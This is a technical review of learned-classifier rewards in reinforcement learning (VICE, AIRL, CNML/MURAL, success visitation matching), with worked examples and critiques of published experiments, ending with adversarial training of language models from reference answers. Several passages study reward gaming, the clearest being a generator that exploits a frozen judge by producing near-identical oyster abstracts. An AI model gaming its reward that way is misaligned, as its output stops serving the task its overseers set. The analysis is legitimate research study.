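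Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, any other transformation can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the environment.

The ideal potential is V(s), the value of the state under the best policy. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s') − V(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. AIRL, from which VICE took its classifier, has a place for exactly this term. Fu, Luo and Levine write the learned part of the classifier as

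f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that in a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the reward term g converges to the true reward and the shaping function h to the value function V, each up to a constant. The paper separates the two because shaping depends on how the environment responds to actions. If a robot's leg is damaged, the old values of γh(s') − h(s) no longer match the changes in its expected return, but g still describes the task.

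VICE has no such term, and a success photograph couldn't supply one, because h(s') needs a next state. Could the VICE reward still be potential-based in disguise? Suppose that a state-only reward ρ(s) equals the true success signal r(s), rescaled, plus shaping:

ρ(s) = a r(s) + b + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with a > 0

The left side does not depend on s', so Φ must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. If the agent can stay where it is as well as move, Φ must be equal at neighbouring states, and therefore everywhere. The shaping term is then a constant, and ρ has one value at all success states and another at all the rest. A state-only reward that rises along the route to the slot doesn't have this form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction more generally, noting that the guarantee covers terms added to the task reward and that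 a reward that replaces the task reward needs its own proof.

One could restore the guarantee by using the classifier's output as a shaping potential. The potential may change during training, as long as each transition receives γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s), where Φ_k is the potential when the agent leaves s and Φ_{k+1} is the potential when it arrives at s'. But this term has to be added to a task reward, and people use VICE because they don't have one.

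### The ideal reward on a five-state chain

Suppose five states lie in a row. The agent starts in state 1 and can step left, step right or stay. Only state 5 counts as success, and all the success examples show it, so p+ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the agent visits all five states equally often, the log density ratio at the goal is log(1/0.2) = log 5 = 1.61. At each of the other states it is log(0/0.2), which is minus infinity.

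State 4 is one step from success and state 1 is four steps away, yet they get the same reward. An agent that has never reached state 5 learns nothing from this reward about which way to go. The ideal classifier therefore guides this agent no better than the true success signal, which is 0 at all four states.

The reward at the goal also depends on how often the agent is already there:

| Share of time at the goal | D at the goal | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
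|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | −0.01 | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| 20% | 0.833 | −0.18 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| 96% | 0.510 | −0.67 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

At the other four states D is 0 throughout, which makes −log(1 − D) zero and the other two rewards minus infinity.

Any guidance between start and goal comes from how the classifier generalises, because a real network can't treat each state separately. If its output changes smoothly with position, the log-odds might be −7, −5, −3, −1 and 1 along the chain, so each step to the right adds 2. But if the agent visits every state equally often, log-odds of −20 at the first four states and 1.61 at the last would fit the training data better, so longer training tends to flatten this slope. The slope can also lead the agent the wrong way. In a maze seen from above, a spot just behind the goal's wall may look almost identical to the goal, and a smooth classifier will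 score it highly even though the way round is long.

The last column of the table shows the reward shrinking as the agent succeeds. With a discount of 0.99, the value of staying at the goal forever is 161 when the reward per step is 1.61, and 4 when it is 0.04. An off-policy agent that learned its value estimates early must therefore reduce them by a factor of 40 while its behaviour improves. With the log-odds reward, the agent still has a strong reason to stay, because leaving remains heavily penalised. With −log(1 − D), its only reason to stay is that the reward is higher at the goal than in other states, and this difference falls from 4.62 to 0.71 between the first row and the last.

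### Saturation

The classifier saturates when it separates the two classes so well that its reward is almost the same over all the states the agent visits. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analysed this problem for image generators in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. In their simplest theorem, the real and generated images occupy two closed, bounded regions that don't touch, so there is some gap δ between them. A classifier can then output 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real images and 0 everywhere within δ/3 of the generated ones, with a smooth transition in between. This classifier makes no mistakes, but it is completely flat around every image in either set, so a generator that learns by following its slope gets no direction from it.

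Regions that cross don't help much. Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so each set lies on a thin surface in the space of possible images. Two such surfaces almost always cross in a set too small to matter, as two curves on a sheet of paper cross at points. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect classifier still exists in this case. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum and both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. To test this, they froze partly trained image generators and trained new classifiers against them. Accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good.

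The theorem doesn't apply directly to VICE, because a VICE agent receives only a reward value for each state and never uses the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. But if that value is the same at every state the agent visits and episodes have a fixed length, every episode has the same return, and no action looks better than any other. Li and colleagues make this connection and add that an unregularised classifier may place its sharp boundary anywhere between the agent's states and the success examples.

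How well the reward guides the agent far from the goal depends on how it is computed from the classifier's output D. If D is 0.0001 at one state and 0.0002 at another that is closer to the goal, the reward −log(1 − D) differs by only 0.0001 between them, which is easily lost in noise, while log D and the log-odds both differ by 0.69. Log D and the log-odds therefore still provide some guidance as long as the classifier ranks the two states correctly. If an implementation sets a lower limit on the log-odds of, say, −5, both states get the same reward.

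With a limited number of photographs, saturation can persist even after the agent has learned the task. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that, with probability 1, two finite samples from continuous distributions share no points, even if the distributions are identical. A large enough network can therefore memorise 100 success photographs and reject every new image of a correctly shelved book because a shadow has moved. The ideal output for a perfect agent is 1/2, but this network outputs almost 0 for the agent's images. The usual defence is regularisation, which makes memorising harder.

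### When an episode can end early

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. If the agent can influence the length, the constant adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of a T-step episode, which favours longer episodes when c is positive and shorter ones when it is negative. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes the same hazard in reward code written by language models, where bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

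Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues use a three-state example to show how this affects adversarial imitation. An expert goes from s1 to s2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can also step back from s2 to s1. Suppose it makes one such detour before going to the goal. Two of its four steps are then s1→s2, and one is s2→goal. For the expert, each is half of the steps, so the ideal classifier outputs D are 1/2 for s1→s2 and 2/3 for s2→goal. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps get rewards of 0.69 and 1.10, and the step back gets 0 because the expert never takes it. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's route.

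An agent that copies the expert perfectly still has an incentive to take a detour. The classifier outputs 1/2 on both of the expert's steps, so each step gives a reward of 0.69 and the direct route is worth 1.38. A single detour would raise the total to 2.05.

If success ends the episode, a VICE agent likewise gains by holding the book just outside the slot. With log D as the reward, each step's reward is negative, so the agent can avoid further negative reward by dropping the book, if that also ends the episode.

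Sometimes the bias suits the task. A walking robot whose episode ends when it falls will learn to stay upright from any positive reward, even one from a classifier that has learned nothing about walking. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that good results in such tasks are weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

Their remedy is to learn the reward after an episode ends instead of assuming it is zero. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and the classifier scores it like any other state. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's don't, the absorbing state is common among the positives and earns a high reward. This works for demonstrations because they show how an episode ends. Success photographs don't show this, so the absorbing state would appear only among the negatives, and the classifier would give every ending a low reward,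 including success. Fixed-length episodes are simpler for a VICE user, who would otherwise have to add the absorbing state to the success examples and keep it distinct from the one that follows a failure.

### A classifier that allows for its own ignorance

Li and colleagues address the flat stretch before the goal. They replace the ordinary classifier with conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which asks how easily the training data could accommodate either label for a given state s. The calculation has three steps:

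1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", fit the classifier, and let p_1 be the probability it gives to success at s.
2. Add s with the label "not success" instead, fit again, and let p_0 be the probability of "not success" at s.
3. Output p_1/(p_1 + p_0).

If the data contain no information about s, either label is easy to fit, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the output is close to 1/2. If s resembles many of the agent's failures, the label "success" is hard to fit and the output is low.

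When every state has its own adjustable probability, the output has an exact formula. Let G be the number of times that s occurs among the success examples, and N the number of times that the agent has visited it. The best-fitting probability of success is the share of positives at that state. Adding one more positive makes it

p_1 = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1)

and adding one more negative instead gives

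p_0 = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1)

The denominators cancel in step 3:

p_1/(p_1 + p_0) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

For a state that never occurs among the examples, this is 1/(N + 2). On the chain, suppose there are 100 success examples and the agent has taken 100 steps, mostly near the start:

| State | Agent's visits N | Examples G | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
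| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The reward now rises all the way to the goal, although the agent has never been there. Li and colleagues use this output directly as the reward. It works like a count-based exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. The entropy term of control as inference provides no such bonus.

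In the formula, though, the slope reflects how rarely the agent has visited a state, not how close that state is to the goal. A dead-end branch that the agent has visited twice also scores 0.25. The method again needs a network that generalises in order to prefer the branch that leads to the goal. In such a network, the label "not success" becomes hard to fit near the success examples, so the output rises there. The theorem doesn't cover that case. The exact method is also impractical with a network because it needs two full training runs for every state it scores. Li and colleagues approximate each run with a single gradient step from specially trained starting weights.

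CNML doesn't stop the reward from fading either. Suppose there are 100 success examples, all at the goal, and 96 of the agent's last 100 steps are at the goal, with one at each of four other states. CNML scores the goal 101/198 = 0.51 and the other states 1/3, while an ordinary classifier scores them 0.51 and 0. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps in the same proportions, CNML scores the other states only 0.01, so their higher scores are mainly a problem with small datasets. The reward is also always positive, which again encourages the agent to delay success if success ends the episode.

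### Adding a true success signal

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, keep the classifier but assume that the agent is told whether each episode succeeded. They sort its past episodes into successes and failures and compare the two sets. Let w+_h(s,a) be the share of successful episodes that contain state s and action a at step h, and w−_h(s,a) the same share for failures. The reward is

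r_h(s,a) = r_out(s) + λ clip_β( log w+_h(s,a) − log w−_h(s,a) )

where r_out is the true success signal and λ is a positive weight. The function clip_β cuts off values above β or below −β. A pair that has never occurred in a successful episode gets −β, even if it has never occurred in a failed one.

The positives now include every step of a successful episode, so the states on the way to the goal earn reward as well. Ignoring actions and step numbers, suppose that successful episodes on the chain spend equal time in all five states, while failed ones spend 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of their time in states 1 to 4. The log ratios for those four states are −1.10, −0.41, 0.80 and 3.00, and the goal gets β. The reward rises along the route even without generalisation. The agent's successes also count as positives, not negatives, so success doesn't erode the reward as it does in VICE.

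Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of success. The theorem holds for any set of past episodes and any positive λ and β. It assumes that:

- each action in a given state always has the same result, although the starting state may be random;
- the states and actions can be counted, and w+ and w− are exact counts from the past episodes;
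- an episode has H steps, and after a success the agent moves to a terminal state that it can enter in no other way.

The proof uses the fact that clipping keeps the added term at or above −λβ. Success is "in reach" at step h if some sequence of actions leads to it in the remaining H − h steps. Once success is out of reach, no successful episode can have contained the agent's current state at that step. The log ratio therefore stays at its lower limit until the episode ends, and the agent receives exactly −λβ at every remaining step, whatever it does.

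Now take a state where success is in reach but hasn't happened yet, and compare two actions. The first puts success out of reach. Because the same action always has the same result, no successful episode can have contained it at this step, so it too earns −λβ. (The published proof leaves this point implicit.) From step h onwards, the total is

−λβ(H − h + 1)

The second action keeps success in reach. For this one the proof works backwards from the last step. At step H, "in reach" means that the agent is already in a success state. For an earlier step, assume that the best continuation from any in-reach state at step h + 1 succeeds. That continuation collects the success reward of 1 somewhere, and no step pays less than −λβ, so the total is at least

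1 − λβ(H − h + 1)

The second action is better by at least 1 for any λ and β. The best policy therefore never puts success out of reach at step h, and the same argument then applies to step h − 1, and so on back to the first step. If success is out of reach from the start, all policies do equally badly.

This reward isn't potential-based, but the result doesn't contradict the converse proved by Ng, Harada and Russell, which applies only when one assumes nothing about the environment. Tsao and colleagues assume that it is deterministic. They also prove less, since their theorem guarantees that the agent succeeds but not that it succeeds quickly. Suppose that H = 10, λβ = 0.5, and all past successes arrived at step 10 by a route that no failed episode shared. The agent earns 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 on that route. On a new route that succeeds in five steps, it earns only 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4, because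 it has never seen any of the route's steps, or the terminal state so early, and it therefore prefers the slower route.

The reward of Tsao and colleagues gives unseen behaviour the lowest possible score, whereas CNML gives it 1/2. Before the first success, their reward is −λβ everywhere, as flat as the ideal VICE reward on the chain. It helps an agent that already succeeds occasionally, and most of their experiments start from a pretrained policy. It also needs a label for every episode, and a person provided these labels for their physical robot.

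In practice, VICE uses one classifier for all steps, which the proof doesn't cover. A state that is promising at step 3 gets the same score at step 98, when there is no time left to finish. An agent could therefore collect reward by moving among promising states without ever succeeding, at least until the classifier's negative examples included enough of its failures.

Tsao and colleagues identify the assumption of determinism as the theorem's main limitation. For example, suppose that action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 60%. The agent has tried A once and succeeded, and has tried B twice, succeeding once. Each action has half of the successes, and B has the only failure. The log ratio is β for A and log 0.5 = −0.69 for B. With λ = 0.1 and β = 2, the added term favours A by 0.27, while the true difference in success favours B by only 0.1. The agent therefore chooses A until more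 trials correct the counts.

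## Simulation experiments: adversarial classifiers against fixed classifiers and true success signals

In simulation, Fu and colleagues first wrote the event probabilities by hand to see how the choice of query changes behaviour. They then learned the probabilities from success examples and compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with the true success signal.

### ANY and ALL with event probabilities written by hand

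In the first stage, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to move to a target position, and a robot arm called Lobber had to throw a block to a target position. Fu and colleagues set the event probability to e^(−d), where d is the distance from the runner or the block to the target, so the probability is 1 at the target and 0.37 at a distance of 1. The ALL query then gives a reward of −d at every step, so the agent does best by keeping its average distance low, whereas under ANY it only needs to get close once.

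| Task | Query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ANY | 1.35 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.46) |
| HalfCheetah | ALL | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.48) |
| HalfCheetah | Random actions | 8.95 (5.37) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber | ANY | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Lobber | ALL | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.21) |
| Lobber | Random actions | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.01) |

The brackets give the spread over five trials. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two queries give about the same average distance from the target, but that ANY gives a smaller minimum distance.

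The ALL row for HalfCheetah gives a minimum distance of 2.01 and an average of 1.33. The smallest distance in an episode can't be larger than the average distance in that episode, and averaging over trials keeps the order, so either the row contains a misprint or the two columns come from different measurements. That leaves Lobber, where the minimum distances for the queries differ by 0.11 and vary by about 0.2 from trial to trial. With five trials for each query, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The difference between the queries follows from their formulas, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

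### Learned event probabilities on three tasks

The second stage used three tasks:

- Maze: a point steers through a small maze to a goal. The agent sees the maze from above in images of 64 by 64 pixels, and had 1,000 success examples.
- Ant: a four-legged robot crawls to a goal three metres away. It observes its joint angles and its position, and had 500 success examples.
- Pusher: an arm with seven joints pushes a cylinder to a goal. It sees images as well as its own joint readings, and had 10,000 success examples.

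The fixed classifier learned from the same success examples and took its negatives from a random policy. A third agent received the true success signal, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 outside it. Fu and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and measured the final distance to the goal, so lower is better:

| Task | Fixed classifier, ALL | Fixed classifier, ANY | VICE, ALL | VICE, ANY | True signal |
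|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 2.71 (0.75) | 3.93 (1.56) | 0.64 (0.32) | 0.62 (0.55) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task and under both queries. Its advantage was far larger than the spread between seeds on Ant and Pusher, but small compared with the spread on Maze. With a fixed classifier, the ant finished about as far from the goal as it had started, and under the ANY query it finished further away. The choice of query made little difference to VICE's results, perhaps because the algorithm trains the classifier in the same way for both.

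The comparison with the true signal is closer. The true signal did better on Maze, so the claim that VICE shapes its reward rests on Ant and Pusher. If the brackets are standard deviations, Pusher is the stronger evidence. Its gap of 0.08 is nearly six times its standard error (the error to expect from so few runs). The gap of 0.97 on Ant is only about 1.6 times its standard error, because the runs with the true signal varied so much. Three runs that ended 0.6 metres from the goal and two that never left the start would average 1.56 with a spread of 1.31, very close to the published 1.61 and 1.35. One would expect such a mixture when an agent either finds the goal by chance or doesn't find it.

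On Pusher, Fu and colleagues also tried a hand-written shaped reward that penalised the distance from the cylinder to the goal and, with a weight of 0.2, the distance from the arm to the cylinder. VICE did about as well. This is the paper's best evidence for shaping, since the hand-written reward needs the cylinder's coordinates and VICE worked from images. However, VICE needed 10,000 images, which are easy to produce in a simulator but would be hard for a person to collect with a camera.

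### What the baselines leave open

Both baselines were fairly easy to beat. An ant that moves its legs at random stays near its starting point, so the fixed classifier only had to tell the start from the goal. A person watching the robot can improve on this by adding the failures that the classifier gets wrong to its training data, as Luo and colleagues did for HIL-SERL. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, presents that approach and VICE as alternatives that differ in how people collect the labels and how the classifier responds when the policy changes. A fixed classifier today would probably also start from a pretrained image network, as Johannsmeier and Narang's did for each of their four assembly tasks. Fu and colleagues showed that VICE beats the simplest fixed classifier but did not test it against a carefully built one.

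The agent with the true signal explored only through random variation in its actions. An agent that also received a bonus for visiting new states might have found the goal on every Ant run. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether VICE's reward is especially informative or whether any incentive to leave the starting point would have been enough.

The tasks may also have suited VICE. The classifier's input included the ant's position, and with no walls in the way, a smooth classifier's output rises along the straight path to the goal.

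### Mazes where VICE gets stuck

Li and colleagues tested VICE on tasks they had chosen for being hard to explore, as a baseline for MURAL, their method based on the CNML classifier. They used seven:

- two mazes, one with an S-shaped corridor and one with a spiral;
- a robot arm that pushes a puck, opens a door to 45 degrees, or picks up a ball and lifts it to a point high above the table (three tasks);
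- an ant that has to walk from one end of a maze to the other;
- a robot hand with 16 joints, mounted on an arm, that moves an object across a table.

Li and colleagues gave the classifiers 150 success examples for each task. The classifiers took coordinates and joint positions as input instead of images, and in the hand task they took only the object's position. Li and colleagues ran five seeds of each method, all with soft actor-critic, and tuned VICE separately for each task, with and without two common kinds of regularisation.

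The baselines fill some of the gaps in the earlier study. They included VICE, VICE with a novelty bonus, a true success signal, a reward equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, a method that learns how many steps separate two states, and two methods that explore without knowing the task. In the mazes, the novelty bonus was based on an exact count of the agent's visits to each place. For the robot arm, it came from random network distillation, which rewards states where a trained network still poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network.

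MURAL did better than all the learned and exploration baselines on all seven tasks, and as well as or better than the straight-line reward. The novelty bonus didn't close the gap, so VICE lacked more than an incentive to visit new states. In the mazes, VICE got stuck and the true signal was too sparse to learn from, so Fu and colleagues' Ant result, where VICE beat the true signal, doesn't carry over to every hard exploration problem.

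Maps of the reward in the S-shaped maze show why. The agent starts at the top left, and the success examples lie at the bottom right. A standard classifier trained to convergence gave a reward only at the goal, much like the true signal. With regularisation and early stopping, its contours became smoother but no longer marked the goal accurately. Plots of the places the agent visited show that, as a result, the VICE agent went where its coordinates were close to those of the success examples and stayed there, with a wall in the way. The MURAL agent got round the wall and had covered only about 70% of the maze by the time it had learned the task.

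Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the three-dimensional ball-lifting task, where they mapped the reward at several heights above the table. The standard classifier had a sharp boundary, while MURAL's reward rose steadily towards the average position of the ball in the success examples, including at heights the robot had never reached.

Measuring only distance makes these failures easy to miss. Li and colleagues plotted both distance to the goal and success rate, and several baselines that seemed to be making progress on distance were stuck on success rate. Fu and colleagues reported only final distances, so an average of 0.64 metres on Ant could come from five runs that all stopped a little short, or from a few that reached the goal and one that didn't.

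Two further experiments tested parts of MURAL separately. In the first, Li and colleagues left out the special training of the classifier's starting weights, and performance dropped sharply. In the second, they removed the success examples from the CNML classifier, which turned it into a pure novelty bonus, and added its output to the reward of a standard classifier. This also did poorly. Apparently, the same classifier has to learn from the success examples and account for its own uncertainty, so that it is most optimistic about unvisited states that resemble success.

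To test where VICE's reward shaping comes from, Li and colleagues cut the S-shaped maze into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and gave each cell the coordinates of some other cell. Neighbouring cells no longer looked alike, so a network could not generalise from one to the next. VICE failed to solve this version, while MURAL still solved it in most runs, though less efficiently than the original. VICE's failure is good evidence that its reward shaping comes from the smoothness of the network.

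In another maze, the agent started in the middle, with five success examples at the far left and five closer reward regions, not covered by the examples, on the right. VICE went left and did not explore the other half. MURAL also went left at first but kept exploring, found the hidden rewards and settled on the right. Li and colleagues count this in MURAL's favour, and it is an advantage if the examples are known to be incomplete. But if a person chose the examples because they want the robot to go left, VICE's behaviour is better.

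With MURAL, a round of 1,000 steps took 1.4 to 2 times as long as with a standard classifier. In the S-shaped maze, for example, it took 39 seconds instead of 24. Exact CNML would have needed more than four hours.

### Letting the positives grow

Tsao and colleagues compared their success visitation matching (SVM) reward, whose positive examples grow with the agent's own labelled successes, with adversarial classifiers on current robot benchmarks. In discussing earlier work, they write that they will show a significant improvement over a group of methods that includes VICE and MURAL, but their baselines include neither. The closest baseline is GAIL-REWARD, a version of adversarial imitation that, like VICE, keeps its positives fixed and uses everything the agent does during training as negatives. Unlike VICE, it uses whole successful episodes as positives and adds the true success signal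 to the classifier's reward.

In most experiments, Tsao and colleagues improved a pretrained policy using either DSRL or residual learning. DSRL applies to policies that turn random noise into actions, and learns which noise to feed in. Residual learning adds a small correction to each action. The simulated tasks were 16 LIBERO kitchen tasks in three scenes and three RoboCasa tasks of moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. Each result is an average over three seeds.

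On LIBERO, SVM with DSRL reached a clearly higher success rate after 200,000 steps than any other method. With residual learning, it either levelled off in at most half as many steps or ended with a higher success rate. Its final success rate was above 80% in all three scenes. On RoboCasa it quickly reached about 90%, while the other methods didn't improve the policy at all. The methods it beat included GAIL-REWARD, the true signal alone, and the true signal with a novelty bonus from random network distillation. Fu and colleagues had left out this last comparison. A learned reward can evidently help more than a general bonus for exploring, at least when it is built from labelled successes and failures. On LIBERO with DSRL, SVM also beat a frozen commercial vision-language model that estimated progress from video frames.

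Tsao and colleagues conclude that the set of positives has to grow during training, but their comparison put fixed positives at a disadvantage. GAIL-REWARD took its positives from just 20 initial episodes, and the starting policy succeeded less than 5% of the time on four of the seven tasks in the second kitchen scene. At a success rate of 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 episodes contain no successes. The classifier would not face this shortage if a person supplied 150 success examples, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The result therefore shows that a handful of early successes isn't enough, but it doesn't show that fixed positives can't work.

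*DistAL* (2026) found a much smaller benefit from dense rewards on related benchmarks. It fine-tunes pretrained robot policies with a distance-based reward, which gave an average success rate 1.2 points higher than a binary success signal did in the same procedure. But the method learns from a fixed set of 50 labelled episodes per task, so the agent does not explore during training, and dense rewards probably help most with exploration.

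The largest policy Tsao and colleagues tested was π0, a general robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. They picked four LIBERO tasks on which it succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. SVM raised its success rate to 90% in about half the steps needed with the true success signal. They didn't run the adversarial baseline in this experiment.

Tsao and colleagues also used a physical arm, a six-joint WidowX, whose starting policy had learned from more than 60,000 recorded episodes of varied tasks. The arm had to put a toy corn cob into a silver pot, open a red drawer, and cover a knife with a cloth, and they measured success over 20 attempts at each point in training. With SVM, its success rate passed 80% on all three tasks. With the true signal alone, it failed to improve on the first two and learned the third more slowly. Each run took 60 to 90 minutes. The physical trials compare SVM only with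 the true signal, so they don't show how an adversarial classifier with fixed positives would have done on the same arm.

### A tie, and the cost of counting successes as failures

Adversarial imitation did much better when the agent learned from scratch. Tsao and colleagues gave every method 200 demonstrations on two tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, Can and Square. GAIL in its original form, without any success signal, did essentially as well as SVM, and both did much better than an agent trained with the true signal. That agent was a strong baseline because its replay buffer held the 200 demonstrations from the start, so it had already seen plenty of reward. This comes closest to repeating, against a stronger baseline, Fu and colleagues' result that a classifier trained without a success signal can guide the agent better than the true signal does. However, the positive examples here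 were complete demonstrations, which cover the route as well as the goal.

Tsao and colleagues explain the tie by noting that an agent starting from scratch fails every time. GAIL's negatives are then all failures, like the SVM's, so the two classifiers learn from nearly the same data.

Another experiment, on Can alone, suggests what happens later. Tsao and colleagues replaced a share α of the failed episodes among SVM's negatives with successful ones. The larger the share, the more slowly the agent learned. A short calculation shows why. If w+ and w− are a state's shares of the successful and failed episodes, the ideal log-odds become

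log w+ − log( α w+ + (1 − α) w− )

which can never exceed log(1/α). With α = 0.1 the most promising state can earn at most 2.3, and with α = 0.5 at most 0.69, even if it has never occurred in a failure. States that occur only in failures are penalised as heavily as before. The classifier therefore still shows the agent what to avoid, but says less and less about which of the remaining states are good.

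In adversarial imitation, α is the agent's own success rate, or its average over the replay buffer. This reconciles the two results, because a fixed α of 0.5 slows the agent from the first episode, whereas GAIL's α starts at zero and grows only once the agent has learned to succeed. It is also consistent with GAIL-REWARD's poor results on LIBERO, where some of the starting policies already succeeded about half the time. For VICE, this implies that fixed positives and unlabelled negatives do less harm to a policy that cannot yet do the task than to one that is already fairly good.

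Some smaller tests bear on choices that VICE users also face. The log-odds gave the most reliable results among several ways of turning the classifier's output into a reward, although all of them beat the true signal alone. Giving the classifier the time step as an input made no difference on average, even though the theorem behind SVM assumes it. Drawing positives and negatives in equal numbers helped only slightly on average but was essential on three of seven tasks. Choosing each action for its immediate classifier score worked much less well than reinforcement learning on the same score, because the agent has to plan for later states.

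### Language models that learn from reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the same training loop, called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), to language models. One language model, the generator, reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A second, the judge, sees only the question and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from a set of reference answers rather than from the generator. That probability is the generator's reward. The judge keeps training on the generator's latest answers, and nobody tells either model whether an answer is correct.

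Bou and colleagues cite GAIL and AIRL as the origin of the idea and don't mention VICE, but in one respect RAL is closer to VICE than to either of them. A reference answer, like a success photograph, shows the end result without the steps that led there, so the generator has to find its own reasoning. RAL also follows the derivation of VICE more faithfully than VICE's own algorithm does. Its judge compares the generator's final answers with reference answers, and final answers are the matching negatives for an AT query about the last step. Differences in reasoning therefore never count as a mismatch, and a perfect generator could bring the judge's output down to 1/2.

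Unlike a VICE agent, which has one set of examples for the whole task, Bou and colleagues' method has a reference answer for each question. They used D itself as the reward, which stays between 0 and 1, because training was more stable. By the small-step calculation used for the other three rewards, this reward lowers D_KL(p+‖m), one of the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To keep the judge from learning too fast, they skipped its updates while its accuracy was above a threshold. In their last experiment, they also mixed in old answers and averaged the judge's weights over time.

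On three tasks with checkable answers, they used the checks only to measure progress. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from three or four given numbers (Countdown), or work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text code for its structure. The table compares RAL with reinforcement learning on the check itself, with the check multiplied by a judge's score, and with supervised training on the reference answers:

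| Task | Check | Check × judge | Supervised | RAL, smallest judge | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Countdown | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Formulas | 0.679 | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 |

The figures are accuracies, except for Countdown, where a well-formed wrong answer also earns 0.2. With a large enough judge, RAL matched training on the check on the first two tasks, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and clearly beat it on the third. RARO, an earlier system, also replaced the check with an adversarial judge, but it was less accurate than training on the check. The combination of check and judge comes from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which uses the judge to keep correct answers close to human ones.

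RAL's advantage on formulas looks like the shaping effect that Fu and colleagues reported. The training algorithm samples eight answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If the generator is right 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong for 66% of the questions, and a check that returns only right or wrong provides no training signal on those questions. A judge can still give higher scores to nearly right answers. Its scores fell as the errors grew, and more consistently with larger judges. On multiplication, its scores still fell as errors grew even when its accuracy had dropped almost to 50%, the level that theory predicts for a generator that matches its references.

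It is less clear how much of RAL's performance came from the reference answers alone. The judge's instructions for Countdown state the rules of a valid solution, and those for multiplication describe the references as exact products. A pretrained model that can do some arithmetic may need little more than that. The instructions for the formula task give no such hint, but plain supervised training did best on that task, at 0.945. RAL also trained for longer than the methods that used the check, and its best judge on Countdown was about 19 times the size of the generator. A VICE classifier that starts with 150 photographs and no knowledge of the world is in a much weaker position.

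The comparison with a frozen judge is the most relevant to VICE. Bou and colleagues asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. In one run they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, as the judge without further training. They showed it a real abstract beside each generated one and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they instead trained a smaller judge alongside the generator, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed as varied as at the start.

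This is classifier exploitation again, with a far more capable classifier than the one Fu and colleagues used. When asked directly, the same Haiku model recognised that the oyster abstracts were not biomedical, but it did not apply this distinction when choosing which abstract looked real. However, the experiment changes several things at once. The frozen judge compared pairs, gave only 0 or 1, and had never trained on the reference set. A judge trained once on the references and then frozen would be the proper counterpart of a fixed classifier, but that run is missing.

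The last task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to pick the generated one, so a perfect imitation would fool them half the time. RAL's abstracts fooled biomedical scientists in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% before training, compared with 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as evaluators were fooled less often, in 35% of comparisons for RAL and 1% or less for the commercial models. Training was unstable, with repeated drops and recoveries.

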